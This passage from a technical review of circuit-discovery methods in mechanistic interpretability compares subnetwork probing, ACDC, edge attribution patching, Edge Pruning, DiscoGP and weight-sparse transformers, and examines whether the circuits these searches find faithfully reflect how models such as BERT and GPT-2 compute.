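| Parsing, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing, probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Parsing, fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Named entities, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
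| Named entities, probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| Named entities, fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

On the pretrained model, the mask beats the probe on every task. Cao and colleagues also report that the mask learns less than the probe on random models, but their table shows this clearly only for named entities with all weights reset. The two score close together on parsing, and the mask scores slightly higher on parts of speech on both random models.

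The comparison with fine-tuning is more favourable, because a mask over neurons has much less power to learn parsing than free weights do. With everything reset, fine-tuning still learns to parse at 74.5, while the mask reaches 39.8. For parts of speech, however, the mask scores 87.5 with a random encoder, only six points below the 93.4 it scores with the pretrained one. Most words usually have the same part of speech from one sentence to the next, so the embeddings alone provide much of the information needed. A researcher who saw only the pretrained score could easily credit the encoder with far more than it contributes.

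These controls don't measure exactly how much the mask learned. Every row includes the trained output layer, and no row shows its effect alone. A random encoder also gives the mask weights that are less useful than a pretrained encoder's, so a mask over pretrained weights may learn more than the controls suggest.

Two further results suggest that the masks found something real in BERT. In the pretrained model, the weights that survived heavy pruning were concentrated in particular layers, lowest for parts of speech, higher for parsing, and highest for named entities. Earlier work had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer. In the random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly across layers. Cao and colleagues also tried a mask with only one gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, and it still did well on parts of speech and parsing. Seventy-two on/off choices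 cannot store the answers for 12,541 training sentences, so nearly all of this mask's performance must come from the encoder and the output layer.

Subnetwork probing is still in use, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues adapted the method to find circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They dropped the trained output layer, filled closed gates with activations from altered prompts instead of zeros, and trained the mask to match the model's own output distribution rather than a set of labels. The last change removes the most direct way for a mask to learn a new task, because the target contains only what the model already does. Senthil Kumar makes the same choice for the same reason when training an adapter. Even with this target, the mask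 can reach the model's outputs by a route that the model does not use.

### How much a mask can hold

A mask with n gates has 2^n possible settings, so it can hold at most n bits of information about the data used to train it. The number of gates varies greatly depending on what each gate controls.

| One gate for each | Model | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | BERT | 72 |
| Attention head | GPT-2 small | 144 |
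| Edge, in Senthil Kumar's graph | GPT-2 small | 2,041 |
| Edge, in Conmy and colleagues' finer graph | GPT-2 small | about 32,000 |
| Weight, in the layers that Zhao and colleagues masked | BERT | 71,368,704 |

SST-2 has about 67,000 training reviews, each with a yes-or-no label, so its labels hold about 67,000 bits. The mask that Zhao and colleagues trained for it has over a thousand gates per label, enough in principle to memorise all the labels many times over. A mask of 2,041 gates could not memorise an arbitrary set of 67,000 labels, even if every setting of the gates gave a different result.

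Sparsity reduces the freedom further. Conmy and colleagues report a circuit of 68 edges out of 32,000. There are about 10^210 ways to choose 68 edges from that many, so specifying one choice takes about 700 bits. Specifying which 5% of 71 million gates to close takes about 20 million bits. A coarser mask is safer in this respect but describes the circuit in less detail. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses edge masks because a mask over components cannot distinguish two circuits that keep the same components but connect them differently.

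Seven hundred bits is still a lot for a few hundred prompts with two possible answers each. Testing the circuit on new prompts guards against memorisation, but a mask can also implement a rule that the model doesn't use and that still works on new prompts.

### Selection among a few thousand edges

Suppose a model has no skill at some task, and each of the 157 edges into GPT-2 small's logits shifts the average margin of the right answer by a random amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With all the edges open, the shifts largely cancel, leaving a total margin that is typically about 12 or 13 in size and equally likely to favour either answer. If a mask closes every edge that pushes towards the wrong answer, about 78 edges remain, with a combined margin of about 63. Real edges are neither random nor independent, and the model's normalisation step would shrink the total, but the example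 shows that selection alone can produce a strong preference that the full model lacks. A later experiment suggests that this can happen in practice, because a mask made a language model with fixed weights perform a nonsense task.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar at the level of edges. They searched GPT-2's finer graph for an IOI circuit, using zero ablation and fixed weights, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of those sizes. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three edges. When they removed any one of the three from the graph, they could still find another good circuit.

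They conclude that many different mechanisms for IOI normally coexist in the model, because the number of possible subgraphs grows quickly with the model's size. Selection by the search seems at least as good an explanation. When they closed the first circuit's edges and left the rest of the network running, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still open. So the second circuit's edges give the right answer when nearly everything else is zero, but not when the rest of the network is active. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the other edges may interfere. Either way, the second circuit's perfect accuracy in isolation is weak evidence that GPT-2 normally uses it.

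A common control is to compare a circuit with random subgraphs of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 of the random subgraphs it was compared with. This shows that size alone does not explain the circuits' performance, but because the random subgraphs were not found by a search, the comparison does not measure what the search contributed. Removing the circuits is more informative about the original models, and it cut accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases. Measuring the search's contribution would require running it again on a network with random weights, as Cao and colleagues did, and scoring the result against the same labels.

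## Searching the graph of a fixed language model

The main methods for finding circuits in a language model with fixed weights differ in how they measure the importance of each part of the graph. ACDC, the oldest, removes each edge in turn and measures how much worse the result gets. Later methods estimate this effect from gradients, or train a gate on every edge at once, so that each gate's value depends on the others. On GPT-2's finer graph of about 32,000 edges, the choice of method affects both the size of the circuit and how closely it matches the model.

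### Closing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues built ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, to automate the kind of search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand for IOI. It needs a set of prompts, an altered version of each prompt and a threshold τ. The search works backwards from the output:

1. Start with every edge open and take the last component in the graph.
2. Close one of the edges that feed it, so that the edge carries its value from the altered prompt.
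3. Run the circuit on the prompts and compute the KL divergence between its output and the full model's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge closed for good. Otherwise open it again.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component back.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The search is slow because it runs the prompts at least once for every edge it tests. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, it took over five hours with 200 IOI prompts and over eleven with 400. The largest model they studied, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, has 3.9 million edges, far too many for this approach.

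ACDC also tests each edge only once. Suppose two edges carry the same information to a component and either is enough. The first edge ACDC tests seems useless because the other is still there, so ACDC removes it. The remaining edge then seems essential, so ACDC keeps it. The order of testing alone determines which of the two ends up in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues checked how much the order matters by shuffling the attention heads within each layer. Heads in a layer work in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary. With the same threshold each time, the IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges were in every circuit, while 608 were in at least one. Under zero ablation, the circuits were larger, with 2,195 edges on average, and overlapped less, with 302 edges in every circuit and 6,951 in at least one.

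### Scoring every edge from a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Closing the edge from writer w to reader r changes r's input by ã − a, the difference between the writer's outputs on the altered and original prompts. If L is the measure of behaviour, a first-order estimate of the effect on L is

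score(w → r) = (ã − a) · ∂L/∂(input of r)

The dot product multiplies the change in the edge's contents by the sensitivity of L to that change. One run on the original prompt and one on the altered prompt produce every a and ã, and a single backward pass produces every gradient. The circuit consists of the k edges with the largest scores. EAP took 21 seconds on Bhaskar and colleagues' 200 prompts.

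The estimate assumes that L keeps changing at the same rate as the edge's value moves from a to ã. This fails when L is saturated, meaning it has levelled off near a. Suppose the probability of the right answer is sigmoid(x), and an edge sets x to 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Closing the edge lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5. But the slope at x = 6 is only 0.0025, so the formula predicts a drop of 0.015. An edge that decides the answer may therefore rank below many that barely matter.

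Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with a variant called EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients. It blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in m equal steps, from the altered prompt to the original, and averages the gradient over the steps:

score(w → r) = (ã − a) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂(input of r), taken at steps 1 to m

In the sigmoid example, five steps give a predicted drop of 0.35, and more steps bring it closer to the true 0.5. Each step requires a backward pass. In a real network, the result is still approximate, because moving the embeddings along a straight line does not move the later activations along a straight line.

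EAP and EAP-IG both score each edge with all the others open. If two edges are interchangeable, both may get low scores, so the circuit could lose both. EAP is also sensitive to details that should not matter. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, EAP selected different edges, and the circuits were less similar as k increased.

### Training all the gates together

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, learns a hard-concrete gate for every edge while the weights stay frozen. Reaching high sparsity was difficult at first, and they solved this by adding a gate for each component that can close all of its outgoing edges at once. They trained for 3,000 steps, raising the target sparsity gradually over the first 2,500.

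Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates. They kept a separate test set of 36,084 prompts, whereas earlier studies had scored circuits on the same prompts used to find them. Every circuit in the table has 96.6% of the edges removed, which leaves about 1,100.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
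| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Picking one of the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, according to Bhaskar and colleagues, so both ACDC and EAP do worse than random guessing here. EAP also loses its speed advantage over Edge Pruning when there are enough prompts, because Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps.

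Edge Pruning can also match ACDC with a much smaller circuit. On IOI, its circuit with 98.8% of edges removed (roughly 400 left) was about as faithful as ACDC's with 96.8% removed (roughly 1,000 left), and performed the task about as well. Both methods searched the same weights, so a better search alone can shrink a circuit considerably. Anyone who compares a weight-updating search with a weak frozen-weight search could mistake this kind of gain for an effect of updating the weights.

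Edge Pruning's advantage was smaller on easier tasks. With a single IOI template, or when the model only had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, it did about as well as the other methods at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time, or estimating their effects linearly, is good enough when the task is simple.

Nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2, so these scores can't show whether a search has found it. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers whose circuits are known in advance. They compiled one program that computes the fraction of x's among the symbols so far and another that reverses a list, which produced transformers with two and three layers. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly under zero ablation.

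This check is useful but easy, because the models are tiny and a compiled program is unlikely to contain the backup heads and overlapping functions that complicate GPT-2. The list-reversing model also needed some tuning, because it was easy to make the sparsity penalty too weak or too strong. A researcher can spot a bad setting here by comparing the result with the known circuit, but can't do this for GPT-2.

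Edge Pruning also found circuits in CodeLlama for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True", either from an instruction alone or after three worked examples. With the instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, against 82% for the full model. With the examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, against 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which by themselves scored 72.5% with the instruction and 68.25% with the examples.

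Each CodeLlama search took about 35 hours on 32 H100s. Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a small part of the resulting circuits, even though these contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges. They hypothesize that a pair of heads work together on expressions of the form "a and b".

### Masking weights as well as edges

An edge mask leaves the inside of each component untouched. The attention heads and MLPs that survive still contain all their weights, including many that the task may not need. DiscoGP, by Yu and colleagues, therefore puts gates on weights as well as edges. It minimises a sum of three terms:

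loss = faithfulness + λc · completeness + λs · density

The original weights stay fixed throughout. The faithfulness term rewards the circuit for giving the same answer as the full model. The completeness term rewards the rest of the model for doing no better than chance when the circuit is removed. The density term penalises the expected share of open gates.

Yu and colleagues tested the circuits under zero ablation. The table gives their results for IOI, as percentages except for the KL divergence. They computed the divergence over the possible answers only, so its values are not comparable to those in the previous table.

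| Search | Weights kept | Edges kept | KL | Accuracy | Accuracy without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mask only | 1.87 | 100 | 0.044 | 98.4 | 50.0 |
| ACDC | 100 | 2.45 | 0.731 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100 | 2.97 | 0.032 | 100 | 57.5 |
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 1.79 | 2.03 | 0.020 | 100 | 49.2 |

The weight mask removed 98% of the weights without simplifying the graph, because a component stays connected unless all of its weights are gone. The joint search removed weights and also simplified the graph. Its accuracy on the other two tasks was 98.0% for grammatical agreement and 98.5% for factual questions, such as naming the capital of Canada.

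ACDC's 51.6% is close to guessing, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the circuits it finds are not faithful. But ACDC normally fills closed edges with activations from altered prompts, so Yu and colleagues tested its circuit under a different rule from the one used to find it. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with zero ablation throughout, its IOI circuits averaged 87.5%. Those circuits kept 6.8% of the edges, nearly three times as many as the original circuit, so the change of rule probably explains only part of the improvement. Removing the original circuit reduced accuracy to 50.6%, so it did contain edges that affected the model's accuracy.

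Yu and colleagues defend the stricter test by measuring how much an edge's contents change under each kind of ablation. On IOI, the activations from the original and altered prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When an unrelated sentence replaced the altered prompt, the similarity was 0.597. A closed edge under interchange ablation therefore still carries nearly everything it carried before. Interchange ablation is designed to do this, so the measurement does not settle which rule is better.

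DiscoGP's search trains for low accuracy when the circuit is removed, so finding it is weaker evidence than it may seem. A joint mask also has far more gates than an edge mask, so it can learn more. On IOI, though, the search over edges alone also reached 100% accuracy, so the extra gates weren't necessary there.

### Masking components and neurons

A graph has far fewer components than edges, so a search that masks components can feasibly gate single neurons. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put hard-concrete gates on whole attention and MLP blocks, heads, and individual neurons. When a gate closes, the component's activation is replaced with its activation from an altered prompt.

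The node pruning paper reports that its search keeps the model's weights fixed, although it calls the search "a single fine-tuning run". The small circuits it finds are therefore not a result of retraining. The algorithm updates only the mask parameters it adds, and for GPT-2 small there are 55,465 of them, one more than the number of gates. Each of the 12 layers has 768 attention neurons, 3,072 hidden MLP neurons and 768 MLP outputs, which makes 55,296 gates, and the 144 heads and 24 blocks bring the total to 55,464.

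On IOI, the node-pruned circuit kept 34 of GPT-2's 144 heads and 6 of its 12 MLPs. Edge Pruning and EAP kept every MLP, but they do not try to remove components, and Haider and colleagues count a component as removed only when it has lost all its connections. The ranking changes when the circuits are compared by number of edges. If every surviving component stays connected to every other, the node-pruned circuit has 6.3% of the model's edges, compared with 5.2% for Edge Pruning and 1.5% for DiscoGP. Running an edge search on the surviving components reduced the 6.3% to 2.9% and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%.

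The circuit differs from the full model more than its accuracy suggests. Its average logit difference was 7.92, more than twice the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the full model, although on different prompts. Its KL divergence from the full model was 0.64. The training loss in the appendix includes a term that compares the right answer with the wrong one, which may have made the circuit favour the right name more strongly than the model does.

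Haider and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.2-1B, a newer model with 512 heads, and kept 58 of them for IOI. Many of these heads had roles similar to those in GPT-2, such as copying the right name or suppressing the repeated one. Five runs from different random starting points gave very similar results, which they take as a sign that the search consistently recovers the same circuit. However, repeated runs can also agree because the search is biased toward one of several possible solutions.

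### Several circuits for one behaviour

Bhaskar and colleagues looked for alternative circuits by running Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The resulting circuits were equally faithful and about the same size, but they did not contain all the same edges. The researchers compared circuits by intersection over union (IoU), the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Most pairs scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which means that 30% to 50% of the edges in those pairs appeared in only one of the two circuits.

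Chen and colleagues went looking for greater differences. They argue that circuit research has relied on an unstated assumption, the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, that a model performs each task through one mechanism or nearly one. Their main experiments use DiscoGP's edge search and require a circuit to work under zero ablation. They call such a circuit a sheaf. To find a different one, they run the search again with an extra penalty,

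λo · (1/|E|) · Σ sigmoid(ℓ), summed over the edges of the earlier circuit

where |E| is the number of edges in the graph and ℓ is the learned parameter of an edge's gate. The penalty makes it costly to reuse an edge but does not forbid it.

The IOI pair described earlier, with 96 edges in common, has an IoU of 4.1%. On eight other datasets covering grammar and Python documentation, the pairs had IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit had at least 91% accuracy. Without the penalty, searches from two random starting points found circuits with an IoU of 18.5% on IOI and 20% to 26% on the other datasets. Repeating a search with new random seeds can therefore make a circuit look more unique than it is.

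The two IOI circuits share many components, with an IoU of 64% when Chen and colleagues count components instead of edges. But each circuit uses about 70% of all components, so two random selections of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 54%.

They then repeated the search 20 times. With the overlap penalty, the IOI circuits averaged 929 edges and together covered 7,382, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. These figures suggest that the circuits share a common core, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against one. If each circuit were a random 3% of the edges, the chance of any edge appearing in all 20 would be practically zero. The search kept selecting the 11 edges despite a penalty on reusing them, and the number of shared edges stayed the same over the last five searches. By themselves, the 11 edges scored over 90% on IOI. An appendix to the paper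 describes such shared edges as possibly indispensable.

### What the three-edge circuit may be doing

Chen and colleagues reduced those 11 edges to the circuit of three, which scores 86.7%. The three edges form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to.

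This suggests a simple explanation for the circuit's success. In this circuit, the head's query and key inputs are both zero, so it should attend equally to every token. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, using a head that normally lowers the score of the right answer.

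Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues don't explain why a second cut does so much more damage when the first already breaks the chain. The result still suggests that the edges matter together, even if the model can work without any one of them.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search, DiscoGP could not find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. They conclude that only the combined task needs the three edges. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in the sentence in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit for either group could succeed by position alone, without detecting which name repeats, so these circuits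 are weak evidence of a second mechanism for IOI.

### Whether many circuits must exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that different circuits with the same behaviour should be common. They treat the contributions of edges to the output as approximately additive, so that a circuit's output depends on the sum of its edges' contributions. They round these sums to a grid with spacing δ. If B is the largest contribution of any edge, circuits with s edges can fall into at most

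(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells of the grid. D is the number of prompts times the number of output values recorded for each. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell and so give nearly the same output. With enough circuits per cell, two of them must also have few edges in common.

The argument is valid only when there are many more circuits than cells, which is unlikely for a realistic set of prompts. The proof uses one edge for each head and MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small, so there are fewer than 2^156 circuits of any given size. The bound on the number of cells at least doubles with every prompt. By 156 prompts, it exceeds the number of circuits, and the proof no longer guarantees a match. A finer graph has more circuits, but with enough prompts the bound exceeds that number as well.

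Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could differ from the full model. The proof separately assumes that their outputs stay close to the full model's, so it shows how several faithful circuits could arise but not that GPT-2 contains them. The main evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

### How the target affects agreement

The most useful of those experiments for choosing a search tests Edge Pruning with two different targets. Chen and colleagues trained the gates either to match the model's whole output distribution or only to get the task right, and ran each version from several random starting points. The table gives the results for IOI.

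| Target | Average edges | Accuracy | Lowest IoU between two circuits | Edges in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output distribution | 499 | 96.95% | 0.34 | 226 |
| Right answer only | 320 | 98.65% | 0.06 | 35 |

Chen and colleagues think the agreement in the first row is a side effect of making the circuit reproduce outputs unrelated to the task. This is partly right, since some of the shared edges probably support general prediction. But a search that scores circuits only on the right answer can also select routes that the model does not use. Circuits that have to match more of the model's behaviour have fewer ways to differ from one another. The larger, more stable circuits are therefore the safer choice for explaining the original model, even though they score slightly lower on the task.

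Neither target tests whether the model itself depends on the edges that the search kept. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on four of their circuits by removing each edge from the full model, then from the circuit, and measuring the KL divergence from the full model's output each time. The two effects were almost proportional, and every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges had a small effect on the circuit and none on the model, perhaps because the model had backups that the circuit lacked. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any finding about a circuit on the full model, whichever method produced it.

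## Models trained with sparse weights, and a test of their circuits

Researchers ran all of these searches on ordinary networks, and most of the faithful circuits they found in GPT-2 have hundreds of edges. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to search. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained new language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, then froze the weights and learned a mask for each task. The training comes before the search and does not target any task, so there is no adapted model to confuse with an original. The circuit could still misdescribe the sparse model, and a 2026 replication found several ways this can happen.

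### Training with most weights at zero

Neurons in an ordinary, or dense, transformer are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Gao and colleagues expected superposition to be harder in a network with few connections. Each neuron in their models can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the stream's vector.

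The models follow the design of GPT-2 with small changes and learn to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and 2,048 channels. At every training step, AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, first updates all the weights. Each weight w in a matrix W then goes through a second step:

w ← w if |w| is among the k largest in W, and 0 otherwise

The number of weights kept, k, is the same fraction of every matrix. Over the first half of training, that fraction falls steadily from all of the weights to a target, which is about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The optimiser keeps computing gradients for zeroed weights, so a connection can return if a single update makes its weight larger than one of the weights kept. Training therefore determines the connections and their values together. Gao and colleagues also tried the hard-concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues on a toy language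 task, but these gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

### Learning a mask for each task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quote to match the opening quote. In others, it closes a list with one bracket or two, distinguishes a "for" loop from a "while" loop, or tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set.

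The mask has one gate per node. A node here is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a residual channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, which makes it a far smaller unit than an edge in GPT-2's graph, which connects whole components.

Each gate has a parameter τ between −1 and 1 and is open when τ is above zero. In a variant of the straight-through estimator, the backward pass uses the slope of sigmoid(τ/T), where T is a temperature. With T at 1, the slope is 0.25 at the threshold and still about 0.20 at either end of the range, so training can easily reopen a closed gate. The search minimises

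task loss + c · (number of open gates)

where c is the price of a node. The task loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, with p the probability of the right continuation. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a p of about 86%. Guessing evenly between the two continuations would give 0.69.

A closed gate holds its node at its average activation over the training data. That data covers all kinds of code, so a closed node carries no information about the specific prompt or the format of the task. Wang and colleagues had averaged over IOI prompts only, which preserved information about the format. In early experiments, interchange ablation made good scores easier to reach, but the circuits left out parts of the computation. For example, in the task with a string or a set, both prompts in a matched pair use the same variable name. A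 node that copies the name has the same activation on both prompts, so replacing one activation with the other changes nothing, even though the model needs the name to look up the type.

Besides the mask, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, in 16 optimisation steps, because the circuits' probabilities are often badly calibrated. They are unsure whether this is principled in general. The scale affects what the target loss of 0.15 means. A circuit that favours the right continuation by a logit margin of only 0.1 on every prompt has a loss of 0.64, barely better than guessing. Multiplying its logits by 20 raises the margin to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13. If the target applies after this correction, a circuit with a tiny but consistent preference can meet it without coming close to the model's own output.

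An automatic tuner also chose the search's settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty c, separately for each model and task. It used 256 pruning runs each time, and the circuits improved greatly between the first runs and the last. Dense models got the same tuning as sparse ones, so the comparison between them is fairer than many in this field.

### Two circuits read by hand

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

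1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP write to two residual channels. One channel is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening quote. It copies the value of the second channel, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

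The head's query at the last token is roughly constant, so the keys alone decide where the head attends. This simplification is good but not exact. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant value on all their training text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the output.

They chose three circuits because these looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand. The 12 nodes are therefore a favourable example, not the algorithm's usual output.

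The circuit for closing lists gives better evidence about the model it came from. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all tokens so far. A later head compares the average with a threshold, and the model closes the list with two brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, the full, unpruned model should make two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average, so that the model closes a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average, so that the model uses only one. The model made both mistakes, and long lists also caused the second mistake in dense models of similar ability. A low loss on the task prompts could not have provided this evidence, because both predictions concern new inputs and the whole network.

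To obtain this circuit, Gao and colleagues used masking, but they also removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two nodes to compensate. In one case, attention layers 2 and 3 wrote closely matching signals to the same channel, so the researchers removed the signal from layer 3 and amplified the one from layer 2. Multiplying a node's output by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its outgoing weights by that constant, so this is a small weight update, like doubling the first edge in the three-edge network. To justify the change, they replaced the layer 3 signal in the full model with a linear function of the layer 2 signal. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they zeroed the layer 3 signal. They warn that rescaling more freely could hide superposition.

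### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model that predict Python equally well. They pruned both for every task at a range of target losses and averaged the number of edges across tasks. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. This figure compares two separately trained models, rather than one model before and after sparse training.

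Some of the difference may arise because the search penalizes nodes, while the comparison counts edges. If ten channels feed ten neurons in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges between them, but in a sparse model only a handful of those 100 weights may be nonzero. Counting edges is reasonable, since each one is a weight that somebody would have to explain, but a 16-fold difference in edges doesn't mean that the dense model needs 16 times as many nodes.

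Making a model sparser at a fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening it while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

They also tested whether the circuits are necessary. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes, the model did far worse on the task. This rules out circuits made of parts the model doesn't use. A node can still play different roles in the model and in the circuit, and neither this test nor the task loss would detect the difference.

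### Drori's four tests

Jacob Drori looked for such differences while working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, another AI company. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights, and three were sparse, with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. He pruned them for three tasks:

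- **Pronouns:** continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she".
- **Simplified IOI:** continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name.
- **Questions:** end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

Drori mostly replicated the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. On the pronoun and IOI tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question task, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from counting edges. However, he did not give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights, so his comparison is only a rough check on the direction of the effect and does not test the figure of 16.

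He also switched from mean ablation to zero ablation for everything that follows, because zero ablation usually gave him much smaller circuits. A commenter on the post who had run similar experiments reported the opposite, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

Drori also tested a task that no model would have learned. He kept the pronoun prompts but changed the answers, so that the correct word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The model already represents whether a name is male or female, but the link from gender to those two words can only have come from the mask. Supermasks show the same effect.

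This weakens one of Gao and colleagues' arguments for mean ablation. They accept that it can push activations to values the model never normally produces, but expect this to harm performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for an ablation picked at random, but a search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that help, so it selects for the rare helpful cases.

The remaining difference, 10 nodes against 30, is somewhat reassuring. It also suggests a useful control, which is to compare the size of a circuit for a real task with that of a circuit for a made-up task with the same prompts. If the real task's circuit is no smaller, its size is not evidence that the model contains that circuit.

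In the pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to one head. In the full model, this head finds the name by attending strongly to it from the last token. The circuit lacks this step because it has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token, much as in the three-edge IOI circuit of Chen and colleagues. The circuit still gives the right answer because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An average over the whole sentence therefore contains little except the name.

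Other nodes stayed in the circuit and changed what they responded to. Drori compared the activations of individual nodes in the pruned and full models:

| Task | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, a node in the first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI, an attention output in the second layer | At the last token, depends on the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
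| Questions, an MLP output in the second layer | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not distinguish questions from statements |

The weights did not change in any of these cases, but the mask had removed most of the inputs that a node's activation depends on. A node can therefore function differently in the circuit than in the full model even when the weights are fixed, and a researcher who labels it from its behaviour in the circuit may give it a role it never had in the model. Comparing the node's activations in the circuit with those in the full model would reveal the difference and takes little compute.

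Drori's last test used prompts slightly outside the set used for pruning. Every IOI prompt in that set had one male and one female name. Two rules fit such prompts equally well: choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or choose the one that doesn't match the second. The rules give opposite answers when both names have the same gender. The full sparse model, with 3,072 channels, was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly follow the first rule.

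Drori pruned this model 100 times, each with a different random starting mask and data order. In 77 runs the loss fell below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they implemented the second rule. Others generalised properly, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

The choice of prompts partly caused this failure. The search used only mixed-gender pairs and scored circuits only on the right pronoun, so nothing in it favored the model's rule over the wrong one. Adding some same-gender prompts would have ruled out the wrong rule, but researchers rarely know in advance which alternative rules their prompts allow. All 100 runs also used the same tuned search settings, which Drori notes could have been an unlucky choice. Other settings could produce a quite different share of bad circuits.

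### Layer normalisation as a loophole

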